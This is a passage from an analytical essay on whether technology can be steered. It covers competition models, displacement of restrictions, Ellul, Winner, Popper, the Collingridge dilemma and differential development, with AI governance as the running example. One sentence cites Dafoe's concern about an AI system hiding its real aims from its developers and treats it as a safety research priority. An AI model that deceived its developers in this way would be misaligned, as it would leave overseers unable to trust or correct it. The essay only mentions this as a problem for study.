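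The number of observations makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. C has only one value each year, so all 82,567 observations share at most 188 values of it, and those values change slowly. Something else that changed over the same decades could explain part of the pattern. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, especially since a state's power partly consists of its technology. They got similar results after removing steel and energy from the index, which partly addresses this problem.

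If the estimate is right, technology spreads more slowly when rivalry is weaker. With C one standard deviation above the average, the same regression implies growth of about 2.9% a year, roughly half the rate when C is one standard deviation below the average. This supports Dafoe's view that competition between states matters a great deal. It does not show that a state can't hold out, because the study measures how fast countries adopt technologies, not what happens to those that refuse. And if the pressure has varied this much in the past, it isn't a constant that every government has to accept.

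### How restraint fails

Restraint can fail even without competition if enough developers are capable of breaking it. Suppose that ten developers decide independently whether to build a dangerous technology, and that each has a 0.9 probability of abstaining in any year. The probability that all ten abstain is:

- for one year, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- for five years running, 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

Suppose ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back from building a technology in any given year. All ten would then hold back in about 35% of years, but the chance of a five-year pause would be only about 0.5%. For an even chance of a five-year pause, each developer would need about a 98.6% chance of holding back each year. Even if most developers were very cautious, someone would probably still build the technology.

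This result assumes that the developers decide independently, but a binding agreement makes their decisions depend on each other. Suppose that an agreement has a 0.95 probability of surviving each year, and that all ten developers abstain while it lasts. The probability of a five-year pause is then at least 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This doesn't require the developers to be more virtuous, because the pause now depends on one agreement lasting five years instead of on fifty separate decisions. The hard part would be getting rival states to sign and enforce such an agreement. Dependence can also make a pause less likely, since one developer's decision to build may frighten the other nine into building too.

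A second model concerns what developers want. Two of them each choose whether to build or hold back, and the numbers show how much a developer values each result:

| Its own choice | The other's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Build | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
| Build | Build | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Build | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by building whatever the other does. Building earns 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Its table differs from the prisoner's dilemma in only one number, but each developer now prefers to hold back if the other does.

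In the stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back has an expected payoff of 3p and building has one of 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p makes holding back better.

The argument that competition *forces* adoption holds only if developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Developers in a stag hunt may also build, but out of distrust, and evidence about each other's intentions could change their minds. The understanding between Tokugawa lords and villagers looks more like a stag hunt, because each side had good reason to leave its guns unused as long as the other did.

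A stag hunt can still go badly when there are many players. Suppose that there are ten developers again and that a single builder spoils restraint for everyone. If each of the other nine holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which is below one half, so the tenth developer builds. If the probability is 0.93 instead, the chance rises to about 52% and the tenth developer holds back, so a small change in trust can reverse everyone's decision.

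Restraint is also more feasible when the same developers face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other builds, then builds in every later round. A developer who builds first gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in each later round, so building first lowers its expected total if the probability of another round is always above one third. This only works if developers can detect cheating and there is a next round. A developer who expects to win outright by moving first has no reason to fear retaliation.

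### How strong the pressure is

That exception is close to Barnett and colleagues' condition of a quick and overwhelming advantage. With a smaller advantage, selection can take decades. If two economies start out equal and the one that adopts a technology grows 1% a year faster, it takes about seventy years to become twice as large as the other. With a 10% difference, it takes about seven. A government with seventy years to respond can find a substitute, negotiate, or adopt the technology later in a form it prefers.

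The military advantage of new weapons can also be smaller than it looks. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy thought that armies usually find ways of fighting that offset deadlier weapons. He also thought that armies absorb new weapons successfully only when they have suitable leadership and their country coordinates its industry, science and armed forces. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. Someone who credits a victory to the winner's weapons may overlook the organisation that made them useful, and a rival that buys the same weapons without that organisation may gain little.

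The theory is also harder to apply where war is rare. Wiblin asked Dafoe whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really chooses its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot, but replied that warnings about falling behind an adversary are still powerful in domestic politics. That is true, but it changes the argument, because a warning works only on leaders who take it seriously, whereas conquest removes a weak state whatever its leaders believe. Economic competition continues in peacetime, but a country that loses markets usually survives, somewhat poorer than it would have been, and its voters may accept that loss. In peacetime, then, competition mostly means that a country loses income if it refuses a technology, and the size of the loss depends on the technology.

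Another problem with vicarious selection is that leaders act on predictions, which governments can seldom check the way engineers check wind tunnel results against real flights. In 1931 Stalin said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under. Germany invaded in 1941. In the late 1950s, however, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to expand its own force. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was well ahead.

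Dafoe concedes that when people have absorbed a threat in this way, one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness is driving them. Anyone trying to steer technology needs to know whether the threat is real, because a government that ignores a real threat leaves its country exposed, while better information may be enough to remove the pressure from an imaginary one. A false belief does the most damage in a stag hunt, where everyone would rather hold back as long as the others do. Parts of the race among AI developers may be a stag hunt, in which case developers will build anyway if each wrongly thinks that the others have started.

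## The argument that no one could know enough to steer

Even if all rivals stopped competing, someone would still have to decide where technology should go. That person or government would have to predict how society will respond to each measure, get enough people to agree on a goal, carry out the plan, and hand it on to successors who won't abandon it. Several writers argue that at least one of these tasks is impossible. If they are right, technology cannot be steered even without competition.

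### Prediction

The bluntest version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician. He killed three people with bombs and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995, as Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, recounts. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole but thinks some of his worries about technology deserve attention. The argument about control comes from Kaczynski's book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), and in Moen's summary it runs roughly as follows:

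1. Nobody can control a society without predicting how it will behave.
2. Small causes can have very large effects in a complex system, so no society can predict its own behaviour for long.
3. Rational control of a society is therefore impossible.

Kaczynski then raises difficulties that would remain even if prediction were possible. People want incompatible things, a ruler depends on subordinates with their own aims, and a ruler's successor may have different values.

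The claim about prediction borrows from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow quickly. Suppose that a forecaster's error doubles every d years. A forecast that starts with an error of e, and becomes useless once the error reaches E, is good for T years:

T = d × log₂(E/e)

If the error in a forecast doubles every two years and the forecaster can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one, the forecast lasts about 13 years. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately adds less than seven years. Nobody has measured this doubling time for a whole society, so this is only an analogy, but it explains why better data might extend a planner's forecasts by surprisingly little.

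Some things about a chaotic system are still easy to predict. Anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though no meteorologist can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the density of transistors on computer chips has grown so regularly that people can predict it quite precisely years ahead. A chip factory can use that forecast, but a government can learn little from it about what people will do with the chips.

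The argument from ignorance is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the path of technology is fixed. Barnett and colleagues say they know roughly where technology is going, while Kaczynski's argument implies that nobody can know. A path could be both fixed and unpredictable, but then nobody could say where it leads. Despite his argument, Kaczynski made a long-range prediction about society himself. Moen reports that he expected intelligent machines to leave people either extinct or living like domestic animals.

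### Drift

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner argues that nobody ends up in control because people develop each technology for narrow purposes, and the technologies then interact in ways that nobody anticipated. He calls the result technological drift. On this view, society has no fixed course, and its destination is highly uncertain.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland, whom Winner calls Lapps, began herding reindeer with snowmobiles instead of skis and dogsleds. A schoolteacher had brought the first machine to the area for fishing trips. Herders found that snowmobiles let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer went wild, and only organised groups on snowmobiles could then round them up. The herds also shrank,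 possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families couldn't keep up with the cost of the machines and had to sell their animals, and a highly equal society very quickly became unequal.

Nobody chose the effects of the herders' decision to use snowmobiles. Under Winner's distinction between choosing and adapting, a herder who bought a snowmobile because the reindeer had already gone wild was adapting. Much of what people call adopting a technology is also adapting in this sense.

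Winner also explains why democratic politics may not correct the drift. American theories of democracy assumed that people notice when something threatens their interests, organise, and bargain with other groups. If a technology's effects are rapid and irreversible, the people it harms will organise too late and can only ask for compensation. Reformers in Winner's time proposed studying the effects of new technologies in advance and warning the groups that stood to lose. He doubted this would be enough, because he thought people were confused about what it would mean to choose or control a technology.

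Winner acknowledges, though, that ignorance about consequences is not new. He quotes Solon, a statesman of ancient Athens, who warned that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. If such ignorance made it impossible to steer technology, it would make it impossible to govern anything else too. There must therefore be another reason why technology is harder to govern than, say, taxation, such as the speed of technology's effects or the difficulty of undoing them.

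### No one at the centre

A plan for the whole technological system would also need information that no planner has. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in pieces scattered among many people. A factory manager knows which machine is idle this week, and a shipper knows which boat is half empty. Prices let such people coordinate without telling a central office what they know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

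Hayek was arguing against central planning of the economy, and his argument works well against a ministry that tries to choose every invention. It is much weaker against general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted laws that prohibit certain poisons or limit working hours. A government that taxes a pollutant doesn't have to know how each factory will reduce it, because the tax changes the price and the managers use their own knowledge to respond. The government does have to know that the pollutant is harmful, and market prices often don't reflect that harm.

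The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that any part of modern society could steer the whole. In his theory, society consists of separate systems such as law, science, politics and the economy, and each deals with events in its own terms. Courts ask whether something is legal, and firms ask whether it is profitable. Politics is only one of these systems, so a government can't directly control the others. It can pass a safety law, but firms will treat the law as a cost and look for the cheapest way to comply.

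Luhmann's theory gives less support to the idea that technology runs itself. *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* points out that he did not count technology among the main systems of modern society. A society without a centre can also still be influenced. If a fine is large enough, a firm concerned only with money will change its product, and the government can usually predict the direction of the change but not specify the result in detail.

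Agreement on a goal may be the harder problem. In *The Technological System*, Ellul discusses a French scientist who thought that well-informed citizens could decide energy policy and listed seven questions they would first have to answer. Ellul replies that energy is one of dozens of such issues and that people have no time to study them all. He adds that studying makes things worse, because citizens discover that the best experts contradict each other. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same book that technicians are the real source of political decisions, since somebody else has to choose between the technicians when they disagree.

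### Ellul's missing feedback

Ellul's term *technique* covers organisations and methods as well as machines. He held that technique is self-augmenting, in that each success creates problems that people can solve only with more technique. Cars, for instance, brought pollution, congestion and urban sprawl, and each called for further innovations. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, notes that he plays down the role of governments and businesses in this growth. The American military funded early electronic computers to improve artillery calculations, and later funded the computer network that became the internet. Officials who fund a technology for a purpose are making a choice, even if they don't foresee all the consequences.

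Ellul's definition is also so broad that the claim is hard to test. A city might deal with congestion by closing streets to cars, which requires hardly any new machinery. But Ellul could count traffic planning, and nearly any other organised response, as a technique. The claim is then close to true by definition, and a government can learn little from it about whether its plan will work.

Ellul's account of feedback is more useful. Feedback is information about the results of a process that people or machines use to correct it. Ellul thought the technological system takes in data only about itself, such as output and speed, and not about its effects on life outside. Correction has to come from people who notice those effects, and they live and work inside the system. The social media algorithms that *Technique and Control* describes fit this well. They constantly adjust to what users do,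 but their designers set them to maximise clicks or time on the platform, so the adjustments can make the product more absorbing without making anyone better off.

That is an argument for measuring something else, and Ellul more or less says so. He writes that people must find a way to bring outside information into the system early enough to change the process at its origin. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* likewise says only that technique is "not yet" able to control its errors. Some ways of doing this already existed when Ellul wrote. Since 1964, for example, British doctors have reported suspected side effects of medicines to a national scheme set up after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

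Ellul expected little help from the state because he thought governments use technology to increase their own power and can hardly decide anything that would reduce it. He quotes Leonid Sedov, a Soviet space official, who declared in 1963 that nothing could stop space research, and he treats the statement as a typical expression of technology's independence. By the mid-1970s, however, the United States had stopped sending people to the Moon and the Soviet Union had abandoned its attempt to do so. Space research continued, but the two governments had changed its content, mostly by withdrawing money.

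Kaczynski took many of his ideas from Ellul and corresponded with him. But Ellul never became an anti-technology radical, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. The Skolt herders could have refused the snowmobile at the start, but by the time they had a reason to, the tame herds were gone.

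Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, attributed this entrenchment to technological momentum. A mature system has specialised equipment, as well as trained staff and investors who need it to continue. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which had learned before the First World War to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. After the war it looked for other uses for its high-pressure plant and the engineers who knew the process, and turned to methanol and then to synthetic petrol. By 1933 the firm that had absorbed BASF had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it welcomed a contract with the Nazi government.

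Momentum also gives early choices more weight, as a simple model shows. Suppose that two designs of a machine have one user each, and that every new user picks a design with a probability equal to its current share of users. Without intervention, each design's expected final share is 50%. If a government recruits one extra user for the first design at the start, that design's expected share rises to 67%. If the government waits until each design has 51 users, the same extra user raises it only to 50.5%. Recruiting the user early therefore has about 34 times the effect, but the government knows far less at that point about which design it should help.

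Momentum can also help with the last of the four tasks, handing a plan on. A plan is more likely to survive if it leaves behind an organisation with staff, a budget and people who depend on it, though Kaczynski was right that successors often have other aims. Some Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and drainage, date from the thirteenth century and have kept roughly the same purpose while windmills gave way to steam engines and then to electric pumps. Their goal is unusually simple, since nearly everyone on the land wants it dry. A goal for technology as a whole would be much harder to write down, and later generations would have more reason to change it. Héder suggests that governments are eager to regulate AI partly because of its potential for lock-in.

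### Steering by correction

The main reply to all these writers is that control does not require long-range prediction. A thermostat doesn't forecast the weather. It compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off, whatever made the room cold. A government could similarly introduce a measure, watch what happens, and adjust it, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended for social reform in general. Some prediction is still necessary, because a thermostat is useless if the heating makes the room colder. But the government needs to predict only the direction of a measure's effect, and only for as long as it takes to see the result.

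Van de Poel applies this reasoning to the Collingridge dilemma. He would delay a technology's entrenchment and use the time to experiment and learn, instead of trying to foresee its effects. He proposes that societies introduce AI gradually, the way doctors test a new drug or vaccine extensively before giving it to everyone. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct and keeping alternatives available, which a government can do without knowing what the effects will be.

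Feedback can fail, however, if the correction arrives too late. Let x be the distance between where things are and where a regulator wants them. In each period the regulator removes a fixed fraction, k, of the distance it last measured. A k above 1 means that it corrects by more than it measured. The table gives the values of k for which x eventually shrinks to nothing:

| Age of the measurement | x stays the same if left alone | x doubles each period if left alone |
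|---|---|---|
| Up to date | k between 0 and 2 | k between 1 and 3 |
| One period old | k between 0 and 1 | No value works |

With old measurements, the regulator has to act gently or it will overshoot in one direction and then the other. If the problem is also doubling each period, gentle corrections can't keep up and strong ones cause wider and wider swings. Real regulators can do better than this simple rule, for example by estimating how much the problem has grown since the last measurement, but that relies on prediction again. They can also measure more often or slow the technology down. Rapid change therefore defeats feedback only when the problem grows faster than anyone can measure and respond.

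A more serious difficulty is that some errors can't be corrected. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government built much stronger sea defences. Nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone. If each of 100 technologies carried an independent 1% risk of such a mistake, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and waiting to see what happens would not improve it.

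Near misses and small trials can give some warning. Trials work best when they resemble full-scale use. One teacher's snowmobile on a fishing trip would have given the Skolts no idea what dozens of them would do to the herds. For a technology whose effects might be both large and permanent, a government can't rely on feedback alone. It has to make some judgement in advance, with the difficulties that Kaczynski and Winner describe.

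### Who "we" are

Control also requires someone to choose the goal, as someone must set a thermostat's temperature. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee asks who people mean when they worry that "we" are losing control of technology. He writes that it can't be all 7.8 billion people then alive, because the idea of so many people jointly controlling anything is absurd. It might be Silicon Valley engineers, Wall Street investors or politicians, but these groups want different things. Lee concludes that "we" never had control and so cannot lose it.

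He reached this view after some forty years of writing software. He used to think of his programs as his own creations, but now believes that the available tools, and the users who adopt or ignore a program, shape it more than its designer's decisions do. He borrows a comparison from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that one could say the sea designs the fishing boats of Brittany, because builders copy the boats that come back and badly made ones sink before anyone can copy them.

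Lee still recommends trying to influence technology. Technology and its users change each other in a loop, so a push at any point can change the outcome. He thinks privacy laws have failed because they target only companies, while users keep clicking "accept", and that teaching the public how such products work might achieve as much as regulating the producers. He compares this to redirecting a supertanker by gentle nudging. A tanker turns because its crew keep nudging it the same way, whereas teachers, regulators, investors and users push technology in many directions. Without a world authority to coordinate them, their efforts may largely cancel out.

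## Local and systemic intervention

A local intervention changes one technology, firm, country or use and leaves the pressures on everyone else as they were. If one company delays a product, for example, its rivals still want the customers. A systemic intervention is meant to change the pressures or rules that act on all developers at once, so that the efforts of many separate people are less likely to cancel out. A tax on the product in every country would give all the companies less reason to make it.

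These definitions leave a gap because one depends on a measure's effects and the other on its purpose. A country might subsidise a technology for its own reasons and accidentally make it cheap for everyone. A treaty intended to bind the whole world might change nothing. Anyone testing the impossibility claim therefore has to look at what measures did as well as what their designers wanted.

### Popper's two kinds of engineer

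Karl Popper drew a similar distinction between two kinds of social planner during the Second World War, when he was trying to explain totalitarianism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the utopian or holistic engineer tries to remodel the whole of society from a blueprint. The piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time to relieve a particular problem, such as unemployment, then checks the results and adjusts. *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on Knowt, lists businesses, schools and the police among Popper's institutions, so a company that changes its own safety rules would also count as a piecemeal engineer.

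Popper thought that larger changes have more unexpected side effects. A planner who has changed ten institutions at once can't tell which change caused which effect and ends up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning". People also fail to behave as the plan requires, so the planner tries to change them. That takes so much power that critics become afraid to report what has gone wrong.

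Popper urged people to shape events rather than accept them as they came. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) opens a chapter on piecemeal engineering with his advice to stop "posing as prophets" and become "the makers of our fate".

Small reforms can each achieve their own purpose while nobody corrects the whole, and together they can produce a system that nobody would have chosen. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* gives American health care as an example. Congress created public insurance for the elderly and many of the poor in 1965, and in 1972 it added people of any age with kidney failure. Later laws added other groups, but millions of people still had no insurance.

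Popper's contrast doesn't exactly match the one between local and systemic measures. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he allowed that a constitutional reform could be piecemeal, although it changes the rules for a whole country. He objected to plans for everything at once, made by people too confident to expect surprises. A worldwide rule with one limited purpose, which governments could revise, might therefore be both piecemeal and systemic. His warnings apply to a scheme to direct all of technology, but much less to a single worldwide rule. However, if such a rule takes effect in every country on the same day, its effects are harder to measure because no country is left for comparison.

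### Three meanings of "local"

People call a measure local because it is small in scale, has a narrow target, or leaves other developers' incentives unchanged. The table sorts typical versions of five AI measures by these meanings.

| Measure | Small in scale? | Narrow in target? | Leaves other developers' incentives unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's safety test before it releases a model | Yes | Yes, one model | Mostly |
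| National liability law for harm from AI | No | No, it covers many products and uses | Only for developers that don't sell in that country |
| Chip export control | No | Yes, one input and certain countries | No, the excluded countries have more reason to make their own chips |
| One company's pause | Yes | Yes, one developer | Mostly, though rivals may gain customers or feel less hurried |
| Verified treaty limiting the largest training runs | No | Yes, one activity | No, if the main developers' governments join |

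The argument from competition depends on the last column. The treaty has a narrow target, like the safety test, but it changes what every member can expect from the others. The export control also changes incentives abroad, but it may intensify the race, so a measure can have effects throughout the system without making it safer.

Whether a measure is local also depends on the system under consideration. The liability law changes the rules for a whole national industry, but it is local on a global scale. It can still affect products elsewhere if foreign developers want to sell in that country and find it cheaper to make one product for every market.

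### The dispute over scale

Developers can seem to have more or less choice depending on how closely a historian examines them. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of the bicycle that became a model for social constructivists. The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked its speed and danger, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. When air tyres appeared in 1888 as a way to reduce vibration, racing cyclists laughed at them because they weren't bothered by vibration. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and the racers wanted the tyres for speed. Pinch and Bijker concluded that no design was best for everyone, because each group wanted the bicycle to solve a different problem.

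A determinist can reply that low bicycles with air tyres won almost everywhere because they were both safer and faster. But rule makers influenced later designs. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the one-hour distance record on a recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back. The following year, the sport's governing body excluded recumbents from ordinary races and records. Recumbents are awkward in traffic, so they might have stayed rare anyway.

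Historians who study longer periods see patterns. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that over the centuries buildings have become taller, transport faster and materials more durable. He quoted the writer Robert Wright, who says archaeologists notice that "the deeper you dig, the simpler the society". Dafoe also observed that scholars who use close-up methods are much more likely to reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study long periods are more likely to reach determinist ones.

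Some constructivists argue that "technology" seen from far enough away is an abstraction, and that writers treat it as a force only because they can no longer see the people making decisions. In any actual meeting, they say, engineers and managers make the decisions, guided by their own interests and ideas. Dafoe considers this unfair. In his comparison with the tides, one group of scientists explains waves by the wind and another by stones thrown into the water. Both groups are right about the waves they study, but they would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect merely because nobody has explained it yet.

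The analogy supports Dafoe's claim that both sides can be right at their own scale, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can intervene. No one can change the Moon's pull on the sea, but the competitive pressure on each developer comes largely from other developers, who could agree to change it. Popper thought long-range forecasts worked only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", such as the solar system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that history contains trends, including one towards better technology, but held that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

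Free choices can also produce a predictable total. Suppose 10,000 engineers independently decide whether to work on a technology, each with a 50% chance of saying yes. About 95% of the time, between 4,900 and 5,100 will say yes. Persuading one of them to refuse reduces the total by one, while a law that lowers everyone's chance to 40% reduces it by about 1,000. But if engineers copy each other, one refusal can spread, so a local measure can change the total by more than one.

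### Restrictions that move activity elsewhere

The essay *On Technological Destiny* argues, as Lee does, that no "we" controls where technology is going. It concludes that individual efforts can therefore change the direction. This doesn't follow, because an effort that nobody overrules can still fail if other people offset it.

Suppose that a region carries out 40% of some activity and halves it. If nothing else changes, the world total falls by 20%. But if three quarters of the lost activity moves abroad, the total falls by only 5%:

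Fall in world total = s × c × (1 − d) = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05

Here s is the region's share of the activity, c is the fraction it cuts, and d is the fraction of the cut that moves elsewhere. If the world began with 100 units, the region falls from 40 to 20 and the rest of the world rises from 60 to 75.

Activity has fallen by 50% in the region and risen by 25% elsewhere, but much of this difference comes from activity that has moved. An official who compared the region with the rest of the world would therefore overestimate the policy's success. Popper's piecemeal engineer could carefully compare expected and actual results and still overestimate it by measuring results only within the region.

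The restriction can even increase total danger. If weaker rules make each unit of the activity twice as dangerous abroad as at home, total danger rises from 160 to 170, or about 6%, although the world has less of the activity. With these numbers, the restriction increases danger whenever the activity is more than a third more dangerous abroad than at home.

The three-quarters figure is only illustrative, and displacement can be much smaller. When the European Union began charging for carbon emissions in 2005, critics feared that factories would leave. The economists Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no sign of this in trade data for European manufacturing, although permits were cheap and many factories received them free. How far activity moves depends partly on whether other places already have the skills and equipment. Even complete displacement takes time, and the government may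 have wanted only a delay.

### Support that spreads

Local support for a technology can have the opposite effect, and Drago uses renewable energy as his main example. Solar panels were once so expensive that they made sense mainly on satellites. In 2000 a German law guaranteed producers about 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity for twenty years, far more than the market price. Factories, increasingly in China, expanded to meet the demand and learned to make panels more cheaply. Adjusted for inflation, panel prices fell from over $100 per watt in 1976 to under 40 cents in 2019.

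The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled. If the world has 1 gigawatt of panels, adding 31 more gigawatts doubles the total five times and lowers the price by about two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Once the world has 1,000 gigawatts, adding the same 31 gigawatts lowers the price by only about 1%. Each panel a government buys early therefore lowers the price far more than one it buys later. Purchases may not have caused the whole fall, however, because cheaper panels also lead people to buy more of them.

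Germany's law had a national target, but the cheaper panels changed the incentives of power companies everywhere. This makes d negative in the displacement formula. If the region cuts 20 units of a harmful activity and the cheaper substitute leads everyone else to cut another 10, the world total falls by 30% instead of 5%.

Drago overstates how far the shift to renewables has gone. He says they produce close to half of all electricity, but that is roughly their share of generating capacity. They produce about a third of the world's electricity, and hydropower is the largest source of that. World coal use also reached a record in 2024. Governments made solar power cheap sooner than it would have been otherwise and changed what power companies build, but the world still hasn't replaced coal, the fuel that does the most damage to the climate.

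### Differential technological development

Solar subsidies are an example of differential technological development, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Dafoe describes three versions of it: developing a safety device for a dangerous machine, a defence against a threat (such as a vaccine for a disease that hasn't spread yet), or a substitute (such as wind power in place of coal).

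His main example is again the seat belt, which he thinks inventors could have had ready when cars arrived, instead of decades later. But in 1885 the American Edward Claghorn patented a belt for securing a person to a fixed object. Getting people to use seat belts took longer. The United States did not require them in all new cars until 1968, and no American state passed a general law requiring people to wear them until 1984. An early invention is therefore not enough if carmakers have little reason to install it and drivers don't want to use it.

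Dafoe thinks differential development is very important but requires two conditions that are hard to meet. First, someone has to identify two viable paths. Finding even one viable next step can make a business rich, so finding another that nobody is already pursuing should be rare. Second, someone has to foresee the consequences of both paths, including the later technologies each would lead to.

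The history of electricity shows why a technology's effects are hard to foresee. *On Technological Destiny* recounts how electric power let factories put machines anywhere instead of close to a steam engine. This helped make the assembly line possible, and many manufacturing jobs then required less skill. Winner argued that nuclear power needs central control and strong security, while solar power suits decentralised politics. Solar power has fitted his argument only in part, because households can make their own electricity but China now dominates every stage of manufacturing the panels.

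AI safety may not require as much foresight. Nearly every developer wants its systems to follow instructions, so, as Wiblin pointed out to Dafoe, nobody has to choose between safe AI and a deliberately unsafe alternative. Supporters of safety research only want more of it than the market would provide.

Dafoe's other worry is that the market would have provided much of this safety work anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop the method, which also made chatbots better products. Dafoe suggests that without safety funding, the market might have produced something similar about two years later. Displacement can affect support as well as restrictions. If a charity pays for ten safety researchers and companies respond by hiring eight fewer, the world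 gains only two.

Some safety work may also hasten the danger. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 argument that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Training models with human feedback is a plausible example, since it made them easier to control and gave companies more reason to build larger ones.

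Dafoe still considers safety research a good bet, but he would concentrate on problems that the market won't solve in time, such as an AI system hiding its real aims from its developers. Weaker systems might never do this, so companies would have little commercial reason to solve the problem before it mattered. Nielsen adds that companies may neglect or even oppose some kinds of safety, and that much of the necessary work concerns society rather than the product. Dafoe's worry about displacement applies least to this kind of work, because companies are unlikely to have planned it.

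Changing the order of inventions also helps only if a defence is possible. Nielsen gives the example of missile shields, which would make a large difference if they came before many countries had long-range missiles. He also fears that researchers will discover cheap methods of mass destruction that small groups could use and that no technology could stop. The only protection against such a method would be to prevent its discovery.

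Drago agrees that differential development is hard, but he thinks a harmful technology creates customers for the remedy, so workers whom AI threatens to replace will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He expects these tools to improve quickly, because they have more potential customers than automation does and consumer companies get feedback faster than companies that sell to large firms. He wants developers to act now, while ordinary people still have money to spend. Drago has a commercial stake, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that learns from one person's data and acts for that person.

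His comparison with solar power has a weakness. Spending on solar panels didn't make coal plants cheaper, but spending on AI tools that assist workers may improve the agents that could replace them, because both often use the same underlying models. Drago's proposal for powerful AI in narrow fields is less exposed to this problem. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and can't replace workers such as accountants.

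### Who gets the gains

Some people give up on changing the order and concentrate on distribution. In a version of this position heavily influenced by Marx, automation is inevitable, but the owners of the machines decide where to use them, how fast to introduce them and who profits, and society can change who owns them.

Mechanize also expects people to share the gains. In a passage Drago quotes, the company argues that governments already redistribute a great deal of income, although the rich would presumably prefer to keep it. Barnett had earlier estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100, so most people might depend entirely on that redistribution. Drago doubts that governments will look after people whose work they don't need, and he gives many oil-rich countries as examples. *Water Above the Ocean*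 expresses the same doubt.

Distribution is easier to change than invention in one respect, because a government can tax a machine after someone has built it. But owners can move their profits to countries with lower taxes. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a systemic measure against this kind of displacement, a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from important parts of it. If automation also takes away workers' bargaining power, as Drago fears, they may have to secure their share beforehand. The timing of automation would then matter even to someone who thinks it is inevitable.

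## Technologies that were restrained and technologies that were not

Governments have tried to stop, delay or confine technologies for centuries. Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Countries could do without nuclear power, for example, because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Restraint can also last for a while if a technology's benefits come slowly. They explain the absence of human clones this way, since a country that cloned people would wait decades or even centuries for a meaningful competitive gain. But they write that efforts to prevent a technology's development "will fail" if it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

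A counterexample to the essay would have to be a technology that people know how to build, have no good substitute for, and expect a large and rapid gain from, but still don't build. A measure that only delays a technology or changes its form does steer it, but doesn't refute the essay.

The table applies the test to the cases that each side cites most. The answers in the middle columns are rough judgements.

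| Technology and restraint | Good substitute? | Quick, large advantage? | What the restraint changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing: licensing and censorship from the 1500s | No | Yes | Who printed, and which books |
| Textile machinery: British export ban, 1774–1843 | No | Yes | Perhaps when rivals got it, and who profited |
| Encryption: American controls in the 1990s | No | Yes | The form of products sold abroad |
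| Nuclear weapons: treaties, alliances and pressure since 1945 | No, except an ally's protection | Yes | Which states have them, and how many |
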